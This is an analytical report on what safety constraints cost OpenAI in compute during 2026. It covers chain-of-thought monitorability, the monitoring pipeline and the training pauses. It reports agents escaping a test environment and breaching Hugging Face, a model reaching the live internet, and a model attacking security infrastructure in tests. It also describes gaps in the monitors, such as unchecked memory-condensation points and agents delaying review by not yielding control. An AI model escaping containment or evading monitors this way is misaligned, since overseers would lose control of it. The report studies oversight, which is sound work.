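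By this measure, most leading reasoning models of 2025 were fairly easy to monitor, and reading the chain of thought worked much better than watching only actions and outputs in almost every setting. But monitorability was very low in one test of sycophancy, where a model changes its behaviour to please a user. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor.

OpenAI also tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps, then changed little. This suggests that ordinary training on outcomes had not yet reduced the monitorability that the rule was meant to protect. However, two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI says that much larger runs might still reduce it.

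Part of that picture later turned out to be a measurement error. In a test of deliberate underperformance, monitorability seemed to fall late in one of the runs. The original method kept every problem where the intervention appeared to have any positive effect. With 30 samples for each condition, chance alone makes about half of all problems with no real effect look slightly positive, so the score included problems where the monitor had no effect to detect. Guan and colleagues now use 18 of the 30 samples to decide whether a problem qualifies and the other 12 to calculate its score. At their threshold, only about one in 40 problems with no effect should qualify by luck, and that luck doesn't carry over into the score. From about step 600 of the run, too few problems qualified for any score to be reliable, so the data don't show that later training made the model's reasoning less readable.

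### What a more readable model costs in compute

OpenAI measured the tax in the same project. It trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied more than a hundredfold, gave each the same kind of reinforcement learning on maths, science and coding, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. It then compared the models' monitorability at equal capability, with capability defined as the average pass rate on three benchmarks of graduate-level science, competition maths and competitive programming.

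A developer can often replace a large model run at low effort with a smaller one run at higher effort. The smaller model writes more reasoning, reaches about the same score and is easier to monitor. It usually needs more compute, and OpenAI calls that extra compute the monitorability tax. Baker and colleagues named a different quantity, which is what a developer gives up by leaving the reasoning out of the reward.

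An invented pair from such a family shows how to calculate it. Let the larger model have 16 times the pretraining compute of the smaller. If the developer increased parameters and training data in equal proportion, the larger model has four times as many parameters and each of its tokens costs about four times as much. Say the larger model solves a set of problems with 1,000 tokens each, and the smaller needs 6,000 for the same score. Then

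tax = (6,000 × 1) ÷ (1,000 × 4) − 1 = 0.5,

or 50 per cent more compute. If the smaller model needed only 4,000 tokens, the tax would be zero.

OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of capability at equal compute. In the example, the developer could have used the extra 50 per cent of compute to let the larger model write 1,500 tokens. If that raised its score from 80 to 82 per cent, choosing the smaller model would have lost the developer two points. The extra compute and the two lost points are two ways of measuring the same choice. OpenAI describes the loss of capability as small.

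Neither figure includes time. A smaller model produces each token faster, but in this example it writes six times as much, so even at twice the speed it would take three times as long. OpenAI leaves elapsed time out of its comparison and says that it may matter for some uses. It probably matters in a self-improvement loop, where a researcher needs an agent's result before starting the next experiment.

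To estimate the tax's effect on the whole loop, suppose a lab's agents use 30 per cent of its research compute and the 50 per cent tax applies to all of it. The same research then needs 15 per cent more compute. If growth comes from outside compute that rises fivefold a year, this causes a fixed lag of about 32 days (ln 1.15 ÷ ln 5 of a year). If slower agents also lengthen each turn of the loop, the lab's rate of progress may also fall.

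Any estimate based on this measurement has limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, and its medium-sized model was noticeably out of line with the others, perhaps by chance. The benchmarks resemble the training tasks, so a smaller model that matches a larger one on competition maths may fall behind on unfamiliar research problems. A smaller model can also replace a larger one only up to the level of performance it can reach, so a lab that wants the best result its largest model can produce has to use that model. At high effort, though, the largest model also writes a good deal of reasoning.

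Developers may be able to give a monitor more reasoning to read while using less extra compute. OpenAI tried asking a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as whether it had used a hint, and giving the monitor the new chain of thought. This improved monitorability, mostly where the original reasoning was short. The follow-up answers helped less when the monitor saw them without the reasoning behind them. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. A developer can ask such questions only in suspicious cases. If one case in 20 needs a follow-up as long as the original reasoning, the extra compute is 5 per cent, a tenth of the tax in the example above.

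OpenAI also found that letting a monitor think for longer improved its predictions faster when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers. The compute this saves on monitoring partly offsets the extra tokens the model uses to keep its reasoning readable, so counting only those tokens would overstate the net compute used.

### The legibility tax

In an earlier OpenAI experiment, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues measured a related loss in accuracy. When they trained a model only to get the right answer to grade-school maths problems, its solutions became harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those of a less heavily trained model.

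To counter this, they trained the large model together with a much smaller one that judged whether solutions were correct. The large model earned reward for solutions that the small one accepted, correct ones in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The wrong solutions gave the small model practice in spotting errors. The helpful solutions became easier for people to check, but they were correct less often than those of a model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues called this difference the legibility tax.

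This remedy rewards the model for how its reasoning reads, which the later rule forbids. The conflict is limited, because the model in the experiment wrote its solution for a reader, while a reasoning model works in a separate space before it answers. A developer can train the answer to be clear without rewarding how the working reads. But as training went on in the experiment, people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so a reward for convincing text can produce text that misleads the reader.

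Later work has mostly measured how legible models' reasoning already is. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used a language model to score each chain of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). They checked the method on deliberately degraded reasoning, then applied it to several leading models on hard benchmarks and found high monitorability. They offer the scores as a way for developers to see how a design decision affects the reasoning. A developer who compared two designs on both these scores and accuracy would have an up-to-date measure of the legibility tax.

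The scores describe a model's normal behaviour and, as Emmons and colleagues stress, can't replace tests in which a model tries to mislead. Normal behaviour may also change with training. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak of OpenAI said models already use words in unusual ways, and heavy reinforcement learning might move their reasoning further from ordinary English. He thought it was unclear how much this hampers monitoring.

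### Why the price is moving

By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that its most capable released model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than Sol overall, so there may be less misbehavior for a monitor to catch. But part of the evidence for good alignment comes from reading the model's reasoning, so the decline in monitorability is still a concern.

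According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI found monitorability significantly lower "across most output token lengths", even for a monitor that could see actions as well as reasoning. If Astra were harder to monitor only because it reasons more briefly, a developer could recover the loss by running it at higher effort. But monitorability fell even at equal output lengths, so a developer who wants the old level has to pay for more tokens than before, if they can restore it at all.

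The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much Astra can do without written reasoning. For each model, it estimated how long humans take on competition maths problems that the model solves 50% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol. AISI notes that the problems may have leaked into Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. It also found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol and uses more unclear phrases, though people can generally still understand it.

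A jump of that size, if it is real, changes the comparison used to measure the tax. Suppose an older model needed 2,000 tokens of reasoning for a task and a newer one needs only 200. Requiring 2,000 tokens would add no expense for the older model but would make the newer model's reasoning ten times as expensive. The newer model's text may also be less informative. A chain of thought is informative largely because the model uses it to reach its answer, and nothing ensures that text the model doesn't need will reflect how it reached that answer.

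Pachocki says OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on this kind of monitoring. One of his three reasons is that reasoning increasingly mixes with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to separate the text they train on from the text they leave alone. To keep the two separate, a developer would have to leave some communication unsupervised or make agents keep their reasoning apart from it. Both options have drawbacks in a loop that depends on many agents working together.

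His next reason is that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it. AISI's tests support this. When an instruction restricted how Astra could write its reasoning, Astra complied in 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for Sol, although its control weakened over longer stretches. A developer has no obvious way to reverse this by using more compute. His last reason is that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning, which is the change AISI tried to measure.

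Sources disagree about whether a change of architecture also contributed to the decline. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* recounts a report by the news site The Information that Astra uses recurrent depth. Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and that the decline does not depend on changes of architecture. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra that attributes the decline to growing capability, but also to architecture, training methods and the wish to save compute. The magazine's account is second-hand and doesn't include how much each factor contributed.

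The cause of the decline affects whether a developer can avoid it. If architecture or efforts to save compute caused most of it, a developer can avoid it by accepting a less efficient model, and could measure the lost efficiency by training both kinds of model. If capability itself caused it, that option may not exist, in which case the developer would have to limit the model's capability or find another way to monitor it. Pachocki says OpenAI is working on interventions to make the reasoning easier to monitor again and on monitors that read a model's internal activity directly, but he doesn't estimate what they would cost.

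He does expect progress to be "increasingly" held up by a lack of confidence in monitoring. If so, the counterfactual run is slower than it first appears, because a developer that gives up readable reasoning must find another way to check that each new model is safe to use. Suppose training on the reasoning made a lab's research 5 per cent faster, but the lab then lost one month in every twelve to extra checks. In a year it would complete 1.05 × 11/12, or about 96 per cent, of the work it would have done with the constraint.

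## Monitoring every training run: OpenAI's 20 per cent overhead

Readable reasoning helps with safety only if a monitor reads it, and monitors need compute too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, puts the overhead at "roughly 20%" of the inference compute being monitored, which is the compute used to run models to produce output. Developers rarely publish the overhead of a within-loop constraint, and this figure is specific enough to convert into an estimate of lost progress.

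### How the monitoring works

OpenAI already monitored the work it considered riskiest, which was its frontier RL runs and the internal use of its best models, but not every run in which a model used tools. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the Hugging Face incident began during internal cybersecurity evaluations in which the company's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running.

In the new system, detectors that use little compute check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute the more serious a case looks. The investigators examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

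OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system first detecting the activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. So up to an hour can pass between the first detection and the pause, even when everyone meets their targets.

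The requirement applies to all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and extended the requirement to all inference in which Astra uses tools. The requirement does not cover pretraining or work with weaker models.

The monitoring runs asynchronously, so an agent keeps working while the monitor reads what it has done. The overhead is therefore mostly compute. If the agent instead had to wait five seconds for approval after each 20-second step, its work would take 25 per cent longer. With asynchronous monitoring, however, an agent can do damage before anyone receives an alert.

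### From overhead to lost progress

The 20 per cent applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* presents it as a fifth of the company's resources, though the article explains the difference. Inference in an RL run includes the model's attempts at tasks but not the updates to its weights. If the attempts used 70 per cent of a run's compute, monitoring them would add 14 per cent to the total.

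OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it now monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out. The August announcement also omits the number of false alarms and the hours lost when teams pause a run. Older data are little help in estimating the monitored share. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put OpenAI's 2024 compute spending at about $6 billion, including $1.8 billion for inference, but that was before agents did much of the company's research.

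We therefore have to assume a share. Suppose the lab's budget is fixed, so that compute for monitors has to come out of other work. This seems close to what happened: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems, in remarks that the blog thezvi quotes. With a 20 per cent overhead, 1/1.2 of the covered compute, or about 83 per cent, remains for useful work. The loss is a sixth of the covered compute, so

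share of total compute lost = covered share ÷ 6.

The covered share here includes the monitors' own compute. The table also converts each loss into a lag, using the formula for a lab whose growth comes from outside compute. The covered shares and growth rates are assumptions.

| Assumed share of compute covered | Useful compute lost | Lag if compute grows fivefold a year | Lag if compute grows 3.3-fold a year |
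|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 8 days | 10 days |
| 50% | 8% | 20 days | 27 days |
| 80% | 13% | 32 days | 44 days |

These lags are fixed. If the 8 per cent loss instead reduced the lab's rate of progress, the lab would be about 30 days behind after one year and 61 after two.

The overhead figure is approximate, and OpenAI says it varies substantially between workloads. If monitoring covered half of all compute, an overhead of 10 per cent would use 4.5 per cent of the total, and an overhead of 40 per cent would use 14 per cent.

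Losing a given share of compute also doesn't reduce progress by the same share. In the earlier example, a lab divides 100 units of compute between its newest model and older ones. If monitoring means that only the newest model's experiments need 20 per cent more compute, the lab makes the most progress by cutting their allocation from 64 units to about 60. Progress then falls by 5.5 per cent, from 50 to 47.3, the same drop that losing 10.7 per cent of its compute would cause. The lag depends on the 10.7 per cent figure, because the lag is how long the lab has to wait for enough extra compute to catch up.

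### Why the first stage saves so much

The simplest alternative would be to have a strong model review everything the agents do. Suppose the agents use 100 units of compute and the review needs 40. All the numbers in this calculation are invented.

OpenAI's cheap detectors are activation probes, small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. The model has to compute those numbers anyway, so the probes add little. Let them cost one unit, and suppose they flag 10 per cent of the traffic, which then goes to the strong reviewer. The total is

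1 + 0.10 × 40 = 5 units,

an eighth of the price of reviewing everything. An investigation that uses ten times as much compute as a review would add only 0.4 units if the reviewer escalated 1 per cent of the traffic it read.

The saving depends on how sensitive a lab makes the probes. If they flagged half the traffic, the first two stages would use 21 units. OpenAI tunes its probes to catch as many cases as possible and accepts more false alarms at this stage, so it gives up part of the saving for better detection.

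Even sensitive probes miss some cases. If they flag 90 per cent of real cases and the reviewer recognises 95 per cent of those it sees, the two stages together catch 85.5 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for the reviewer alone. OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5 per cent of the traffic they don't flag. In the example, this brings the total to 6.8 units but raises the catch rate only to about 86 per cent. The sample is more useful for measuring what the probes miss, since each real case in it suggests about 20 in all the unflagged traffic.

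Some of OpenAI's most important workloads don't get the saving. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, frontier RL runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the model-based reviewer. In the example, monitoring would add 40 per cent to the compute for that work and less than 7 per cent elsewhere. If two fifths of a lab's covered compute were in the 40 per cent group, its average overhead would be about 20 per cent. OpenAI has not published its own breakdown. If its overhead follows a similar pattern, the average understates the overhead on the self-improvement loop, because frontier training and AI-written code contribute most directly to the next model.

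### False alarms and lost hours

Serious incidents are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. A lab might run 10,000 jobs a day, one of which involves a real breach. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of breaches and wrongly flags one harmless job in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms a day and 0.9 true ones, so only about one alert in 12 would be real. If the false-alarm rate fell by a factor of ten, nearly half of the alerts would be real.

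OpenAI has published counts for an earlier monitor, which reviewed coding agents' sessions after they ended. It covered tens of millions of sessions in its first five months, according to Entrelíneas' *Dos agentes de inteligencia artificial de OpenAI* (2026). About 1,000 sessions raised moderate alerts that needed human review, and none reached the highest severity. That is about seven alerts a day, which a small team can manage. But the count could also be low because the monitor missed many problems, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that, as of March 2026, OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how often it missed them.

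False alarms have limited how OpenAI uses the newer system. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Paging is off for internal Codex traffic and limited to working hours for other traffic. OpenAI has therefore handled part of the problem by accepting a slower human response. Round-the-clock attention to every workload would require more staff or fewer false alarms, in addition to the 20 per cent overhead.

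When a false alarm does stop a job, the lost time adds to the overhead. A 20 per cent overhead takes a sixth of a job's compute, equivalent to 28 hours in a week of continuous running, so false alarms would have to stop the job for 28 hours a week to waste as much compute as the monitoring uses. If responders clear most alerts within the 30-minute window, the pauses are probably a small part of the total loss.

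That could change with a safeguard OpenAI was still building in October, which would pause activity automatically if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. If it covered a job whose alerts people read only in working hours, a false alarm late on a Friday afternoon could stop the job at 6 p.m. and leave it idle until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. The lab might use the chips for other work, but anyone who needed the result would still have to wait.

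Control Room, a central service that OpenAI introduced in November to stop research jobs, could also cause lost hours. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how every request for model output needs the service's authorisation, so that a decision to end a job takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the system denies all inference requests from research, which would affect every connected job at once. Research would lose about nine hours a year if the service were available 99.9 per cent of the time, and 88 hours if it were available 99 per cent of the time.

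### Whether the overhead has fallen

OpenAI described its system again on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Diario TI's detailed account of that post gives no new overhead figure, so it is unclear whether the 20 per cent has fallen. No other developer is known to have published a comparable figure.

Several changes would tend to raise the overhead. METR and Redwood Research tested the version of the system in use until 21 July, before the expansion. According to Diario TI's summary of their findings, about 10 per cent of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, because the system did not check the points where an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. An agent could also postpone a review indefinitely by continuing to act without handing control back to the user. OpenAI now reviews Codex traffic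 and frontier RL runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its work, and it is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. More frequent reviews will probably use more compute, especially if each one has to reread the earlier context.

Better monitors may also need more compute. In OpenAI's tests, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on the weaker Terra and Luna models, partly because OpenAI had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol. The company did not publish the detection rates, so outsiders can't compare the extra detection with the extra compute. More accurate probes could reduce the overhead, since they might allow OpenAI to put frontier runs through the low-compute first stage as well.

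The total compute used for monitoring can rise even while the overhead falls, because OpenAI has also extended its coverage. By late October, according to Diario TI, OpenAI was monitoring most workloads for models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, as well as all internal Codex traffic. If the covered share of a lab's compute grew from 50 to 80 per cent while the overhead fell from 20 to 12 per cent, monitoring would still take up slightly more of the lab's total compute, rising from 8.3 to 8.6 per cent.

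OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks the monitors' flags throughout RL training and uses them to decide whether to continue or change a run. This can offset some of the compute spent on monitoring, because stopping a bad run early saves the compute that the rest of the run would have used.

Monitoring may also prevent incidents that would interrupt research. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors running, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it already understood. A case from September is better evidence because nobody knew about it in advance. A model in training reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions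 during training* reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

If monitoring covers half of a lab's compute, it uses about as much compute in a year as the whole lab uses in 30 days. Preventing one incident that would have stopped all research for two weeks would save nearly half that much compute.

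## OpenAI's training pauses and where the compute went

OpenAI paused much of its frontier training twice in 2026, for two weeks in the summer and for 11 days from 20 September. Between the two pauses it restricted work with a single model, Astra, and it later published figures on where the freed compute went. Unlike a monitor, which uses compute for as long as the work goes on, a pause leaves the chips free, so what the lab loses depends largely on whether it has other useful work for them.

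### From the July shutdown to the October restart

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service used for training, which gives each task a separate space to run code. It later restored the service with significant extra restrictions. The company also stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might have internet access. OpenAI explained in August that it then reviewed each workload to decide which could resume.

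The two-week pause covered RL training on the latest models intended for deployment, including some of Astra's. OpenAI announced it on 18 August, after it had ended, and did not give its dates. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the GPUs (computing chips) in Astra-class RL experiments were used to test the new safety and security measures, so the pause probably fell within those 18 days. Some coverage suggested that the pause was still under way. Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development*, told radio listeners on 24 August that OpenAI had "hit pause for two weeks" on Astra and was making its testing safer before starting again.

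The Astra restrictions came next, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains why. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, which its rules define, roughly, as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August it announced a pause in all internal Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued in the meantime.

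OpenAI's largest planned RL run was also still on hold on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted it on 28 August but kept holding back some smaller experimental runs. The hold on the largest run therefore lasted at least 10 days, and at most 39 if it began no earlier than the July shutdown. OpenAI has called the run both "planned" and "restarted", so it is unclear whether it had begun before the hold.

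Reports give two dates for the September incident. A syndicated article, NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, puts it on 2 September. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, puts it on 20 September. The later date is almost certainly right, because Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. The earlier date may be a typo that dropped the zero from "20".

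OpenAI used those 11 days to have teams of AI agents attack its research environments, and it fixed the flaws they found before resuming training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 23 October, OpenAI announced a longer-lasting rule, under which it trains frontier models without access to the live internet.

### One week of figures

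OpenAI has published one measurement of how a restriction affected its use of compute. It reports that in the week after 7 August, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other classes rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the Astra decline. The analysis covers only RL workloads and gives these changes as percentages, but these are enough to work out how large Astra's share was and how far the total fell.

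Let *A* be the allocation to Astra-class models before the restriction and *O* the allocation to all the others. The GPUs that the others gained equal 85 per cent of those that Astra lost:

0.172 × *O* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*, and so *O* = 2.93 × *A*.

Astra's share was therefore 1 ÷ 3.93, or about a quarter of the compute analysed. The total fell only by the part of Astra's loss that the other models did not take up, which is 0.15 × 0.592 × 25.5 per cent, or 2.3 per cent. For every 1,000 GPUs in the analysis, the change looks like this:

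| Model class | Before the restriction | Following week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 255 | 104 | −151 |
| All others | 745 | 873 | +128 |
| Total | 1,000 | 977 | −23 |

The 85 per cent offset is approximate, but its exact value makes little difference. If the true offset was 80 per cent, Astra had 27 per cent of the compute and the total fell by 3.2 per cent. If it was 90 per cent, Astra had 24 per cent and the total fell by 1.4 per cent. OpenAI may have used the remaining 23 GPUs for pretraining or other work outside the analysis.

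OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with substitution, meaning that researchers moved compute from restricted work to unrestricted work. It says the pattern also fits anecdotal reports that researchers found other uses for compute they could no longer use on Astra.

### How much the figures can show

A before-and-after comparison does not show what would have happened without the restrictions, and the starting week here was unusual because the July shutdown had already reduced RL training. That is why OpenAI writes that Astra's allocation fell "a further" 59.2 per cent. If the earlier measures had already halved the allocation, for example, it would have ended about 80 per cent below its early-July level, and the published percentage would understate how much Astra work the whole series of restrictions displaced.

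The rise in other work may overstate substitution, because teams were still restarting their experiments after the shutdown and allocation to other models might have grown that week anyway. If it would have grown by 5 per cent, that growth accounts for 37 of the 128 extra GPUs, and the remaining 91 offset only 60 per cent of Astra's loss. OpenAI would need figures for several normal weeks to separate recovery from substitution.

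It is also unclear how much ordinary research the restriction displaced. Most of Astra's RL compute between 20 July and 6 August went to testing the new safeguards. If that was still true in the last week of the period, ordinary research used less than half of Astra's allocation. But the allocation fell by more than half, so some of the drop must have come from the tests, perhaps because the new rules interrupted them or because they were finished.

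The most important limit is that a GPU allocation is not research progress. A chip that moves from Astra to an older model counts the same before and after, even if the new experiment teaches the researchers much less. Let *v* be the research value of a GPU working on another model, where a GPU working on Astra has a value of 1. The share of research value lost in the week is then

(151 − 128*v*) ÷ (255 + 745*v*).

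| Assumed value of a GPU on another model (*v*) | Research value lost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 0 | 59% |

The true *v* probably depends on the kind of research. A more efficient training method may work on several models, so researchers can often test it on an older one, but teaching Astra to follow its security restrictions requires Astra itself. Without the restriction, OpenAI would probably have divided its compute between Astra and older models so that *v* was near 1 for the last GPU assigned to each. With the restriction, each additional GPU moved to older models probably went to a less promising experiment.

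The value of *v* also determines what OpenAI would gain from extra secure capacity. If one more GPU becomes secure enough to run Astra, the lab gains 1 − *v* of the GPU's full value, because the GPU would otherwise have done other work worth *v*. At a *v* of 0.8, the shadow price of a secure GPU is a fifth of its full value. Over a longer period, *v* could fall if researchers run out of good experiments on older models, or rise if they redesign their projects to depend less on the newest one.

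### What substitution does to a safety rule

OpenAI could hold Astra to stricter security without leaving much of its RL compute idle, because it could use that compute for other work. Being able to shift compute this way makes a constraint easier for a developer to keep.

But judging by the same figures, the self-improvement loop seems to have hardly slowed. Experiments on other models can produce better training methods, which can then be used for Astra's successor. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concludes that the compute "moved rather than stopped". It describes this as being in tension with the essay Pachocki published the same day, in which he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry has shared safety standards.

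Which reading matters more depends on the rule's purpose. OpenAI restricted Astra to keep a model with dangerous cyber abilities out of weakly protected environments. For that purpose, it doesn't matter that other experiments expanded, and it's good news that the restriction held OpenAI back so little. A rule meant to give safety research time to catch up would have achieved very little by restricting a single model, unless work on the other models contributed much less to the next generation than work on Astra.

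Even the narrower purpose requires the models that took up the compute to be safer to work with. OpenAI tested whether a model would try to compromise the surrounding security infrastructure when its assigned task was extremely hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI hasn't said which models gained compute in August. If Sol was among them, some of the work moved from Astra, the more capable hacker, to a model that broke the rules more often. Astra's test results may make it look safer than it is, though. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers found Astra could tell it was being tested around half the time.

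A rule could be harder to avoid if it applied to every model above a certain level of capability. The Greek outlet InfoCom reported in December that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had proposed common standards of this kind. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set threshold. A lab could then not avoid the rule by switching to another equally capable model, although it could still move compute to models below the threshold.

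A lab close to the limit could also move compute to methods whose gains the threshold measures poorly. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in combination with other evaluations. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The lab might therefore move compute from pretraining to reasoning, and its models would become more capable without crossing the threshold unless the other evaluations detected the improvement.

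OpenAI instead concludes from its data that debates about the pace of AI should also consider how best to use the compute that new controls affect. One possible use is safety work. The company moved Astra's safety and alignment workloads into the secure environments first, which made other Astra research wait longer. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI also used a vast amount of computing power on agents that searched its training environments for weaknesses. Such a search displaces less research during a pause, when much of the competing work has already stopped.

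### "Great cost and delays"

Allocated GPUs fell by only 2 per cent, but in its August post OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards. Both can be accurate, because the post covers the whole period since 20 July, and the July measures were much broader than the Astra rule. When OpenAI shut down a service that its training relied on, researchers couldn't avoid the problem by choosing another model. OpenAI reports "a sharp decline in RL training compute" at that point, while teams adapted their workflows to the restricted environment. The two episodes suggest that a constraint disrupts research more when it applies to infrastructure that many projects share than when it applies to one model.

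GPU figures also leave out staff time. Mia Glaese, who oversees model evaluations and alignment at OpenAI, told Ruwitch that the response had been "an all-hands-on-deck effort". An engineer who spends August moving Astra's workloads to a secure cluster isn't improving the next model, even if every GPU is in use for other experiments.

The pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If all research had stopped for that time, the lab would have ended up at most 25 days behind. That lag would not keep growing, as it would if a constraint slowed research continuously, and it might shrink. A lab that relies entirely on its own models for progress stays 11 days behind after an 11-day stop. But if progress depends on the total compute the lab has used, and its compute supply grows fivefold a year, then a year later the lab can do the missed work in 2.2 days.

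The September pause may also have affected the loop because it covered internal inference, the company's own use of its frontier models. Researchers who lose their best coding agent work more slowly, even on projects that weren't paused. How much progress they lose depends on how much better the newest model is than the next best one available. As an invented example, suppose the newest model makes them three times as fast as they would be without AI, and an older one makes them two and a half times as fast. If they used the older model for 11 days, they would lose 1.8 days of normal progress. If they had no agents at all for those 11 days, they would lose 7.3.

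OpenAI also delayed the release of Astra. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official who said that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the model. OpenAI later confirmed that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It shipped Astra on 3 September, so the restrictions of 7 August can account for a delay of at most 27 days. The delay they caused was probably shorter, since OpenAI is unlikely to have had the model ready to ship on the day it found the problem, but nobody outside the company can calculate it without the original release date. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers at first, so other customers initially went without them.

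Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. The effect on capability research depends on how much it shifted and for how long. Assuming, as before, that compute grows fivefold a year, a permanent shift of, say, 5 to 10 per cent would put capability research about 12 to 24 days behind. If the shift includes compute for monitoring, some of this delay is already included in the delay from the 20 per cent monitoring overhead, and adding the two would count it twice.

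According to InfoCom, OpenAI says that suspending training and evaluation hurt its competitive position, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. OpenAI has reason to stress this loss, because it is also arguing for common standards that would remove the disadvantage of being careful. The loss may still be real. Rodriguez calls the summer pause an expensive decision and points out that each week of delay gives rivals a chance to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers.

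Altman has said he would accept much larger losses. In remarks quoted in Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, he imagines telling investors that the company must make a decision "extremely against your financial interest" for the good of humanity. The pauses of 2026 are weak evidence that OpenAI would make such a decision, because they were short and, in the one week with published figures, nearly all of the compute stayed in use.

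### Training without the live internet

Unlike the pauses, the offline rule has no end date. Frontier models in training can still use browsers, computer-use tools and code environments, but only inside a secure environment with no connection to the live web. For this, OpenAI built what it calls an "offline world" of indexed and cached web material, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company says training and most evaluation don't need the live internet.

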